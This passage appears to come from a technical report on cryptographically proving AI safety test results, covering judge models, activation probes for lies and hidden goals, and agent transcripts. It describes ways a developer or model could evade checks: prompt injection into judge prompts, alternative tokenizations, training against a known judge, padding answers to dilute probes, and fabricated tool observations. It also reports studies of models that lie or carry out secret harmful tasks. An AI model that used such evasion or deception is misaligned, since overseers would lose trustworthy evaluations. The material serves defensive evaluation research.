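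Even the smaller margin can let a developer hide a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers. Suppose "I" has a probability of 99.9%, "Sure" has 0.1%, and both are in the same group, with "I" first. The rule chooses "Sure" only when the draw falls in the last 0.1% of the group's range. The margin is wide enough that the system would accept "I" there too, so the developer could choose "I" every time and the proof would still pass. Sable's exact rule accepts only one token for each draw.

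## Answers graded by a second model

The failure rates in the last section count harmful answers, so they depend on a rule for deciding which answers are harmful. Checking answers against a list of phrases works badly. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested a phrase detector that labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The detector also missed most refusals that deflected the request without saying no. Most free-text safety tests therefore use a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the answer and gives a verdict.

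Like any other marking program, the judge has to go into the circuit only when the answers stay hidden.

### The statement for two models

Let J be the judge with weights V. A template G places a request and an answer into a fixed grading prompt, and a rule R turns the judge's output into 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful. The claim that the judge flags at most k of n answers is then:

> There exist weights W, a random number ρ, answers y₁, …, yₙ and judge outputs t₁, …, tₙ such that Commit(W, ρ) = C_W, F(W, xᵢ) = yᵢ and J(V, G(xᵢ, yᵢ)) = tᵢ for every i, and R(t₁) + … + R(tₙ) ≤ k.

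Here the judge's weights, the template and the rule are public. If the judge is secret, it needs its own commitment, and V becomes part of the witness. The developer can also prove the two halves separately, as long as both statements refer to the same commitment to the answers.

Leaving such details out of the statement is risky. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) prove the outputs of reward models, which are judges that return a number instead of a verdict. For comparison, they made six kinds of substitution in the information attached to an ordinary inference proof, such as the request and the model version. The proof remained valid every time because its statement did not mention any of that information.

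### From one vocabulary to another

The tested model and the judge usually split text into tokens differently. One might treat "harmless" as a single token and the other as "harm" and "less". If the answers are hidden, the circuit has to convert the tested model's tokens into the judge's. It looks up the characters of each answer token in a table, joins them, and checks that the judge's tokens spell the same text.

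The circuit must check that the judge's tokens spell the answer correctly and that they are the ones the judge's tokenizer would produce. Without the second check, the developer could choose among many token sequences that spell the same text. If 20 words in an answer can each be split in two ways, there are about a million versions, and the developer might find one that the judge marks harmless.

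Another danger is an answer that contains an end-of-message marker followed by new instructions to the judge. Song prevents this in FlashProve-Next by tokenizing the template and the inserted text separately, so inserted text can never become a control token. An answer can still include a plain statement that it is harmless, and a weak judge may grade it as harmless because of that statement.

Liao and colleagues leave tokenization out of their proof, which begins after the text has become a list of numbers. If the tested model's answer is hidden, such a proof does not show that the judge model was given that answer.

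The easiest solution is to use a judge with the same vocabulary as the tested model, because the circuit can then copy the tokens across. Such a judge usually comes from the same model family, however, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour answers they wrote themselves.

### Choosing the judge and reading its verdict

The rule R needs a result for every possible judge output, including a refusal to grade. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which compares judges on human rights questions, one judge's safety filter blocked it from grading many of the answers that violated those rights. If a model gives 20 harmful answers and such a judge refuses to grade eight of them, a rule that skips missing verdicts would count at most 12. A rule that flags everything except the exact word "harmless" would also count the refusals, but it would falsely flag a few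 answers when the judge words its verdict oddly.

The judge must also be converted to an integer model, which changes some of its decisions. Liao and colleagues' converted reward models preferred the same answer as the originals in 93.5% to 99% of pairs. Error rates measured on the original judge may therefore not apply to the one in the circuit.

The grading prompt can matter as much as the judge. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini was asked to detect malicious instructions hidden in outside text, and it missed 60% of them with a plain prompt but 6% with a carefully selected one. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that the best prompt depends heavily on which model is judging. A developer could easily pick a lenient prompt, so the tester should choose the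 judge and prompt together and register both before the random draw.

If the judge explains its verdicts, the explanations must stay in the witness along with the answers, because they may quote them.

### What the judge adds to the cost

Solberg's proving times for Qwen2.5-32B are equivalent to 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. The time needed to prove a judge's grading therefore depends on the judge's size and the combined length of the request, the answer and the grading instructions.

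Sable proves a request and answer totaling 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. If a judge with 8 billion parameters reads those tokens plus 500 tokens of grading instructions, it adds about 25 seconds at the same rate, or 27%. For 1,000 answers, that is about 7 GPU-hours and $18. A judge as large as the tested model adds 103 seconds, which more than doubles the proving time. Having the smaller judge write 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict adds another 3 seconds. Converting the tokens probably takes well under a million lookups, which is negligible.

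These estimates may be optimistic for hidden answers, because Sable lacks zero knowledge. Liao and colleagues' system, which keeps the text out of the public statement, needed 50 to 206 seconds for reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters reading 128 to 1,024 tokens. At Sable's rate, the largest of those cases would take about 6 seconds. But FlashProve hides its data and runs at close to Sable's speed per active parameter, so zero knowledge alone doesn't necessarily make the judge much slower.

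### From flagged answers to harmful answers

The proof establishes that this judge, with this prompt, flagged at most k answers. The tester wants to know how many answers were harmful. To get from one to the other, the tester needs two error rates: the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, c, and the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, w. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the rates as follows:

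> flagged rate = w + (c − w) × true rate

Rearranging gives:

> true rate = (flagged rate − w) / (c − w)

Suppose the judge flags 2% of 10,000 answers, catches 90% of harmful ones and passes 99% of harmless ones. The true rate of harmful answers is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. About 112 answers are harmful and the judge catches 101 of them, while the other 99 of its 200 flags are false. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers but still flags 2% of all answers, the true rate is about 2.0%.

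When harm is rare, false flags matter at least as much as missed harm:

| Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | True rate when the judge flags 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 2% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2% | 0% |

The two error rates are estimated outside the proof from human labels, and a small set of labels gives only rough estimates. Feng and colleagues therefore lower the permitted number of flags. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of a model's answers are harmful. If the second model were known to flag exactly 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones, a tested model with exactly 2% harmful answers would get about 278 flags in 10,000 answers. If people have labelled only 100 harmful and 400 harmless answers, Feng and colleagues' formula allows at most 192 flags. The model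 with 200 flags then fails, although the best estimate of its harmful rate is 1.1%.

Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about false flags. With 4,000 labelled harmless answers instead of 400, the limit rises to 239 and the model passes. The parties can calculate this limit before the test and use it as k in the statement, so the circuit doesn't have to change.

Feng and colleagues assume that the labelled answers come from the same source as the tested ones. If the labelled answers come from another model, the correction may be wrong no matter how many of them there are.

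### How reliable judges are

Published measurements of how well judge models agree with people vary widely, partly because researchers test the judges on different kinds of answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, one person labelled 185 responses without seeing the verdicts of the judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two agreed on whether a response was unsafe with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* concludes that judge models are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks.

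*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports lower agreement. GPT-4o agreed with the human label on 103 of 132 answers, and Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, agreed on 102. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which automatic judges disagreed, so it was harder than a typical test.

The correction needs the share of harmful answers the judge misses and the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, and overall agreement with human graders gives neither. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that a judge agreed with human experts on 234 of 270 answers. It gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but these are shares of all 270 answers. Its other figures imply that about 195 of the answers were harmful and 75 harmless, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the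 harmless ones. If the judge made false flags at that rate in a proved test, it would flag about 13% of a perfectly safe model's answers. Plain refusals are probably easier to grade than the answers in this sample, but the tester would have to measure that.

The least favourable results are in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers. The answers came from four open models, mostly under attacks designed to break their safety training. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals. The study is therefore good evidence that judges raise false alarms on difficult answers, but weak evidence of how much harm they miss.

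In *UDHRBench*, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar, used as judges, all missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar's ratio of missed violations to wrong flags was between 14 and 20 to one without worked examples in the prompt, and about five to one with them.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that judges handle explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. The study measured the consistency of verdicts and had no human labels, so it cannot supply error rates. But it suggests that testers should not apply error rates measured on violent content to, say, advice on handling pathogens.

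### Proving that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a way to prove, without a circuit, that a judge checked an answer. The judge is a guardrail, a filter that checks an AI agent's replies before users see them. The developer runs a public program that includes the guardrail in an isolated part of a processor, then loads the private agent into the program. The hardware signs a hash of the program together with a hash of the request and the reply. A user can check the signature in about 5 milliseconds.

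The arrangement made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, whereas proving a run in a circuit takes tens of times as long as the run itself. But users have to trust the cloud provider's hardware. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, users also had to trust an outside service, because the program sent the text to Llama Guard 3 over the internet. The signature therefore shows that the program called the service, but not that the service ran the right model.

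Jin and colleagues warn that their system should not be advertised as a proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. Since the guardrail must be public, a malicious developer can also search for harmful replies that it misses. Both warnings apply to a judge written as a circuit, because stronger evidence that the judge ran does not make its verdicts more accurate.

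### Guarantees for a grading prompt

Jawad and colleagues offer a guarantee about the verdicts themselves. They look for a grading prompt that misses no more than a chosen share of attacks while passing as many harmless inputs as possible. In the simpler of their two methods, a program writes 20 candidate prompts using one set of labelled examples. Each candidate then grades a separate set, and the method calculates a statistical bound on how high its true miss rate could plausibly be. The method discards every prompt whose bound exceeds the chosen share and picks the remaining prompt that passes the most harmless inputs.

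A tester who compares 20 prompts, like one who registers 20 tests, can allow each only a twentieth of the permitted error, and so needs more labels. If the tester accepts a 10% chance of certifying a bad prompt, a single prompt must catch all of 22 attacks to show a miss rate below 10%. With 20 candidates, a prompt must catch all of 51 attacks to show the same rate, and all of 528 to show a miss rate below 1%.

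The other method rewrites prompts in response to their results, while restricting what the search can learn from the separate set. It found a certifiable prompt in all 12 of the prompt-injection settings that Jawad and colleagues tried, compared with eight for the simpler method. Every certified prompt stayed within its target on fresh data. Strict targets could lead to many false alarms. At a 10% limit, one prompt missed only 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

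This kind of guarantee is useful even without a good estimate of how often the judge flags harmless answers. If the judge misses at most 10% of harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers is at most the flagged rate divided by 0.9. A flagged rate of 2% means a true rate of at most about 2.2%, apart from sampling error.

The guarantee holds only if the new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones and the judge does not change. The tester would therefore have to certify the integer version of the judge. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the judge. Jawad and colleagues tested attackers who could try up to 100 variations of each attack. Their strictest prompt still missed no more than 7%, while prompts from two ordinary optimisation methods missed about 80%. They describe this test as a check on robustness, not as part of the guarantee.

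### Training against a known judge

A developer who knows which judge will be used can train the model on that judge's verdicts. Training then rewards any answer the judge marks harmless, even if it is harmful, so the model may learn to word harmful answers in ways that this judge marks harmless. This can happen unintentionally if the developer uses the same judge in its ordinary safety training.

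*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. It also cites a study in which optimised text could make judges pass every harmful answer.

Suppose the tester's labels show that a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, but it catches only 20% of harmful answers from a model trained against it. If 10% of that model's answers are harmful, the judge flags 2.9% of the total. Applying the usual correction with the 90% and 1% rates gives an estimate of 2.1% harmful answers, about a fifth of the true rate.

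The error rates are averages over a set of answers, whereas a proof system's soundness has to hold against every prover strategy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* argues that a model can act as the checker in such a system only if its chance of passing a false claim stays within a fixed limit whatever strategy the prover uses. None of the judges above has such a limit.

Keeping the judge secret stops the developer from training the model directly against it. The tester can commit to a judge, then reveal it only after the developer has committed to the model and its answers. The developer can then prove the verdicts without showing anyone the answers. But a revealed judge can't be reused, and its replacement needs new human labels. The developer can also train against public judges, which may share the secret judge's weaknesses. If the tester never reveals the judge, it can be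 reused, but the tester then has to read the answers and prove the verdicts itself.

Using several judges makes evasion harder if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of harmful answers independently, all three miss 0.1%. In practice they probably share many mistakes, because developers train them on similar data. Flagging an answer if any judge marks it harmful also raises the false-flag rate from 1% to about 3%, and proving three judges takes three times as much computation. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) tested seven judges and found that telling them which model had written an answer changed their scores. It proposes that judges commit to their scores before they receive the model's name. A fixed grading template can leave the name out, although a judge might still recognise the model's style.

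An audit checks for the judge's mistakes on the tested model's own answers. After the developer commits to the answers, people read a random sample of those the judge passed. Even a small audit is a strong defence against a judge that has failed badly. In the example of the model trained against its judge, about 8% of the passed answers are harmful, so a sample of 50 would include no harmful answers only about 1.4% of the time.

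Sampling is much less informative about small errors. For the earlier model with a true rate of 1.1%, only about one passed answer in 900 is harmful, so a sample of 50 would usually contain none. The developer also has to let someone read the 50 sampled answers, though this is far fewer than the 10,000 that the judge graded in private.

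## Scores read from a model's internal activations

A judge model sees only text, and some lies look exactly like honest answers. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, studied two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one of them had the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was true. A small classifier that read the models' activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

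A probe is a classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. To train one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, record its activations and fit a formula that separates the examples by label. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers have also built probes to detect deception, leaks of private data and a model's recognition that it is being tested, though probes for test recognition had little success in Donnelly and colleagues' experiments.

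### A few thousand extra multiplications

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activation vector h at a named layer and token, multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, and adds the products and a constant:

> score = w · h + b

The probe flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ. If h is (4, −1, 2), w is (1, 3, −2) and b is 5, the score is 4 − 3 − 4 + 5 = 2. Many probes then turn the score into a probability, but the circuit can skip that step, because a higher score always means a higher probability. For example, a probability above 90% corresponds to a score above about 2.2.

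A proof of inference already has h in its witness. The claim that a probe does not flag the text x is then:

> There exist weights W and a random number ρ such that Commit(W, ρ) = C_W and w · H(W, x) + b ≤ τ.

Here H runs the committed model on x and returns the vector at the chosen layer and token. In Qwen2.5-32B this vector has 5,120 entries, so the probe adds 5,120 multiplications to the roughly 32.5 billion the model needs per token. If the probe reads a layer halfway through the model, the prover can stop there and save about half the work. But proving that the model also wrote x requires running all the layers.

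The score is a sum, so it can wrap around if it gets too large. Sable stores the residual stream in 24 bits, so a probe with 8-bit weights could produce a sum of over 5 trillion, far above Sable's prime. If the probe instead reads the row after Sable has reduced it to 8 bits, the sum stays below 83 million.

As with the two-weight model, proving the verdict is safer than publishing the score, because exact scores from 5,120 independent public probes on the same token would reveal all of h.

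Liao and colleagues have already proved the computation of reward models that end in a linear function of the last token's activations. The proof covers this step and the layers before it. A linear probe does the same calculation, usually at an earlier layer.

### Pooling over tokens

An answer may have hundreds of tokens, so a probe needs a rule for combining their scores. For an average, the circuit adds the n scores and compares the total with n × τ, where τ is the threshold, which avoids a division. For a maximum, it checks that each score is at most τ. An attention probe calculates a weighted average whose weights are exponentials of another linear function, so its circuit needs a lookup table like the one for the model's own attention.

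The choice matters most for long texts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes only on shorter text, then tested them on cyberattack requests hidden in very long prompts full of code.

| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
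| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average fails because the harmless text outweighs the request. If 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 each score 10 points higher than the rest, the average rises by less than 0.001. A developer could exploit this in a test by making the model pad its answers with harmless text. Taking the maximum score prevents that, but false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer. Prompts this long also far exceed the 16,384 tokens that Solberg proved with Sable.

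Small neural networks also fit in the circuit. A probe with one hidden layer of 256 units needs about 1.3 million multiplications per token, less than 0.01% of what the model itself needs. The strongest probe in *Telling FIBS* is a small transformer that reads six layers at many tokens. It also relies on a question added to the conversation, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe scores the activations once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and uses the difference between the two scores. The circuit must therefore run the model with both replies, and the statement being proved must specify the question's exact wording.

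### Rounding near the threshold

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models and compared their verdicts when the batch size and number format changed. When both runs read the same prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed, and these were very close to the threshold. When the models generated text and the two runs produced different tokens, 12.9% of verdicts changed, so differences in the generated text are a much bigger problem than small differences in activations.

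A probe can score text that the model didn't write. The integer model's answers often diverge from the native model's, and the tester can avoid this by running the integer model on the native model's answer. But the proof then no longer shows where the answer came from.

The probe also needs converting. Sable's conversion program rotates the residual stream, so w needs the same rotation to keep w · h unchanged; without it, the score is meaningless. As with a judge, the tester should measure the probe's error rates on the integer model.

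### LatentAudit

*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) puts an activation check into a zero-knowledge circuit. The system monitors models that answer questions from retrieved documents and flags answers that the documents do not support.

It compares two vectors. For the answer, it picks the eight most distinctive tokens and averages their activations at a middle layer, which is layer 16 for Llama-3-8B. For the documents, a small separate model computes a vector that represents their meaning, and a linear map fitted to 200 examples converts it to the same length. LatentAudit then calculates the Mahalanobis distance between the answer vector a and the document vector e:

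> D = √((a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e))

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each entry normally varies and how the entries vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to differences in directions that normally vary little. Suppose the two vectors differ only by 3 in one entry and by 1 in another, and these entries are independent, with variances of 9 and 0.25. Then D² is 9/9 + 1/0.25 = 5, and the smaller difference contributes four times as much as the larger.

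An answer fails if D exceeds a threshold, about 5.4 in the paper's examples. The answer "Yes, the therapy reduces mortality" has a D of 3.2 when the document reports a reduction and 7.8 when it reports no effect.

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, LatentAudit reached an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached 0.948 but took about 5.3 seconds per answer, while LatentAudit took 0.77 milliseconds. Half of the test cases were unsupported answers, which Yu and colleagues created by replacing the documents with contradictory ones. Unsupported answers are harder to detect when the documents cover the right topic but lack the needed evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two documents, the AUROC for these cases was between 0.82 and 0.86.

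The circuit works with whole numbers, so Yu and colleagues measured the effect of rounding. The rule kept 99.8% of its AUROC with 16 bits of precision and 82.4% with 8 bits. They give the proving time at 16 bits as 11.2 milliseconds in one comparison and 11.9 in another. The largest change in D they measured from rounding was about 0.04, so they lower the threshold by that amount to guard against unsupported answers passing only because of rounding. However, 0.04 is not a proven limit.

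### What LatentAudit's circuit leaves out

Yu and colleagues keep the proof fast by leaving the language model out of the circuit. The public inputs are the threshold, a hash of the answer's record and an audit number. The witness contains the vectors a and e and the matrix Σ⁻¹. According to the paper, the circuit subtracts one vector from the other and checks the distance against the threshold.

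That description doesn't require the vector a to come from the model. A developer can set a equal to e, or fill Σ⁻¹ with zeros, to make the distance zero and get a valid proof for any answer. This is the same gap as in the benefit example, and the public hash doesn't close it because neither of the paper's two constraints ties the hash to the vectors.

Yu and colleagues say that their proof certifies a correctly computed score and makes no claim about how good the signal is. More precisely, it certifies the arithmetic on whatever vectors the prover supplied. A complete proof would also need:

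- a run of the committed model over the question, the documents and the answer, up to the layer that the rule reads;
- the selection of the eight tokens and the calculation of their average;
- the separate model and the linear map, applied to documents that the tester supplied or an outside service signed;
- commitments to Σ⁻¹, the linear map and the threshold from before the test.

The first item takes most of the proving time. At Sable's rate, proving half the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens takes about 11 seconds, about a thousand times as long as LatentAudit's 11.2 milliseconds. Also proving that the model wrote the answer would double the time.

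The model and the probe can still be proved separately. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model one layer at a time. If the proof for layer 16 includes a commitment to that layer's output, a short proof of the probe can refer to the same commitment. The developer could then add more probes without proving the model again.

### Who chooses the probe

If the activations are properly bound to the model, a passing score shows that this probe did not flag this text. What this implies about safety depends on the examples and labels used to build the probe.

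Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probe on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the final reply contains a statement that the model believes is false. Most of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. A comparison with Claude Fable 5's verdicts suggested that about 0.74% of the labels were wrong. The probe is not designed to detect answers that mislead without saying anything false. Kramár and colleagues instead had cybersecurity experts label short attack requests. When another model supplies the labels, the probe can learn that model's mistakes.

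A developer who can choose the layer after seeing the results has many chances to pass. The developer should therefore commit to the layer, the pooling rule, the probe and the threshold before the test.

A safety test shouldn't simply reuse a deployed monitor's threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all of Gemini's traffic is harmless. A safety test can tolerate many more false alarms. Mistakes in setting the threshold can also distort the results. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-examined a deception probe that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with false alarms on 1% of honest answers, and found that it caught 73.2% after an error in the code that set the threshold was corrected.

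A tester without access to the weights cannot train a probe, because training requires activations. The developer can train one instead, and the tester can check it with the same kind of proof. After the developer commits to the model and the probe, the tester reveals some labelled texts, and the developer proves how many the probe flags. This gives the tester the probe's error rates on that model, though lies written for a test may be easier to detect than the model's own lies.

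### After a change of weights

A developer who updates the model may want to keep the old probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how well old probes work after an update, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Reducing the precision of the weights or activations lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%. Across all updates, 57% of privacy probes and 8% of refusal probes lost that much.

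*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that refusal training harmed probes much more than reduced precision did. *NeuroFilter* (2026) advises retraining privacy probes after any fine-tuning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on a small model that was still being trained fell to near chance within 1,500 steps.

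The information usually remains in the activations, but in a different direction. Duan and Dingeto both restored old probes with a correction that maps the new activations onto the old ones without labels. Duan's version repaired all 111 cases that needed it. In a proof, the developer would have to commit to the correction before the test, because a freely chosen correction could map every activation to a passing score.

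The commitment to a probe should therefore name the weights the probe was validated on, and new weights should require a new validation. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that training can also make a probe stop working while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### Accuracy on realistic cases

In one of the best recent results, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, which gives an agent an ordinary task and secret instructions to carry out a harmful one. The strongest probe detected the harmful steps with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. The agents were told to misbehave, so the result may not carry over to a model that misbehaves on its own.

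Cooney and colleagues got much worse results on 13 models that they had trained to conceal a behaviour or belief. Their two probes and a third method, based on the probabilities of the model's replies, had a balanced accuracy of 81% to 85% on models instructed to lie but only 50% to 65% on the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Hollinsworth and colleagues later reported that their larger probes work well in this setting, with an AUROC of up to 99.7%.

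A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low catch rate at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on agents that sometimes made false reports about everyday tasks. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of honest turns, it caught only 18.9% of the runs with false reports. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them, although there were only 37 such runs.

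Suppose a probe had these rates for single answers, and a model lied in 100 of its 10,000 answers. At the strictest threshold, the probe would flag about 118 answers, compared with 100 for a completely honest model. Chance alone often moves such a count by 10 or more, so the test could barely distinguish the two models. At the loosest threshold, the probe would flag about 595 answers compared with 500, a difference of more than four standard deviations. A threshold that would cause too many false alarms in daily use can therefore work better for estimating a rate.

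Zhang and colleagues had an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, process transcripts of Gemini's runs, and applied the probe to the open model's activations, not Gemini's. A proof of this setup would cover how the open model processed the text, much like a proof of a judge model. A separate proof would be needed to show that Gemini, the hidden model, wrote the text.

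## Agent tasks, adversarial search and claims about every input

The tests described so far end when the model finishes an answer. An agent takes many steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a payment service. At each step the model writes an action and the tool returns an observation, which the model reads before choosing its next action. An evaluator can then check what the model did, for example whether it used a password that nobody had given it.

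Write aₜ for the action at step t and oₜ for the observation that follows it. The claim that the model takes no forbidden action on a task x begins:

> There exist weights W, a random number ρ and a transcript a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T such that Commit(W, ρ) = C_W, F(W, x followed by a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁) = aₜ for every t, and no aₜ is on the forbidden list.

As written, the statement lets the developer make up the observations. If the model searches for a password file, the developer can reply "file not found", and the model may carry on harmlessly. The statement therefore needs a condition on every oₜ. To meet it, the developer can simulate the environment inside the proof or supply records signed by an outside party. Otherwise the observations remain an unproved input.

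### Simulating the environment

If the environment is a program, the developer can prove the environment's run along with the model's. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) can run a simulated file system or online shop inside a proof, just as it could run unit tests. The clock and any random numbers have to come from the public inputs or the seed, so that the run has only one possible result.

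Such a proof covers the simulator as written, including its bugs. In March 2026, Babbush and Neven announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had found a way to greatly reduce the resources a quantum computer would need to break the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. To avoid helping attackers, Google kept the method's list of quantum operations secret and used a zkVM to prove facts about it. A public program ran the list on 9,024 random inputs, checked the results and counted the operations.

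In April the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result than Google's, and Google's own verifier accepted it. According to the company's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the false proof gave a count of zero Toffoli gates, an especially resource-intensive kind of operation, for a list of operations that contained almost six million of them. Google's program did not reject invalid operation codes, and a carefully chosen code carried out the operation without adding to the count. Google has since fixed the program, and the bugs do not affect Google's scientific claims.

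In an agent test, a similar bug might let an action change a file without being recorded in the log that the scoring program reads. If the transcript is part of the witness, outsiders would not notice the strange action. Trail of Bits suspects that Google's programmers left out memory checks to reduce the computation needed for the proof. The designer of a simulated test would be tempted to do the same, since every extra instruction adds proving time.

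### Accepting signed records

A simulator cannot replace the live web for an agent that needs it. Ordinary encrypted web connections use a protocol called TLS, in which both ends share the same keys. The user cannot prove to a third party what a website sent, because the user could have forged the reply. Methods known as zkTLS solve this, often by giving a notary part of the user's key. The user can then prove that a particular website sent a particular text while keeping the rest of the session private.

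*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes an agent that makes one proof per turn. Each proof combines a zkTLS check of outside responses with a zkVM run of the agent's own tools, and refers to a hash of the previous state, so nobody can later remove a turn. The language model in that design is an outside service, so the record shows that the service sent a reply, but not which weights produced it. *VET Your Agent* (2025) supports several kinds of evidence, including notarized web sessions, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs. *Proof of Execution* (2026) adds a record of whether the agent had permission for each action, which a proof of correct computation does not establish.

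A signature identifies the sender but does not guarantee that the content is true, because a developer that runs the website can make it send anything. To prevent this in a safety test, the tester can run the environment and sign each observation together with a session number and a hash of the transcript so far. Without the hash, the developer could substitute an observation from another run. The tester also knows how many sessions it opened, so it can count an abandoned session as a failure. It sees the agent's actions but not the model's weights.

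### Leaving the observations unproved

According to Song, FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that outside tools' outputs are true. These outputs are part of the witness, and the proof covers only what the committed model did after receiving them.

This is enough if the tester writes the observations in advance and makes them public inputs. The tester could supply a 30-step transcript in which an agent has found a password, and the developer would prove the model's next action. But the model did not produce those 30 actions, and it might never have reached that point by itself.

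*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) argues that zero-knowledge proofs are a poor fit for personal agents, because they take minutes to generate and because a model can correctly compute a false answer. The delay matters little in a safety test, since the developer can generate the proof after the run. False answers are also less of a problem, because the test concerns what the model did. The objection is stronger when applied to the observations the model receives, because a flawless proof of how it responded to an invented web page doesn't show how it responds to real ones.

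### Proving a whole transcript at once

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof of the model with proofs of its tools. It covers the model's complete computation, from looking up each token's vector to choosing the next token, and requires a zkTLS or zkVM proof for every observation.

zkAgent proves the entire transcript in one pass through the model, as Sable does with a finished answer. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each step adds 400 tokens. One pass covers 16,000 tokens. Separate proofs for each step would repeat all the earlier text every time and cover 328,000.

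For a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token to prove, or about 205 seconds in total, and 0.42 seconds to verify. Proving is 767 times faster than with zkGPT, an earlier system. On a real coding-assistant run, proving took 99.74 seconds and verification took 0.28 seconds. Wang and colleagues also designed their integer conversion so that an honest prover can always produce a proof, which Sable does not guarantee.

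GPT-2 is far too weak for the agent tasks that worry evaluators. Sable gives a better idea of the proving time and cost, since it took 398 seconds and 28 cents to prove 16,384 tokens of a 32.5-billion-parameter model. For an agent task, though, its statement would have to exempt observations from the rule for choosing tokens. Proving a run ten times as long would take between one and six hours, because the work in attention grows with the square of the length.

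Many agents also summarise their earlier work and delete the original text when their context window fills up. Each summary starts a new pass, and the statement has to link the passes. FlashProve-Next links conversation turns with a public hash of the hidden history, and the next turn's proof must match that hash.

### Why the step limit belongs in the claim

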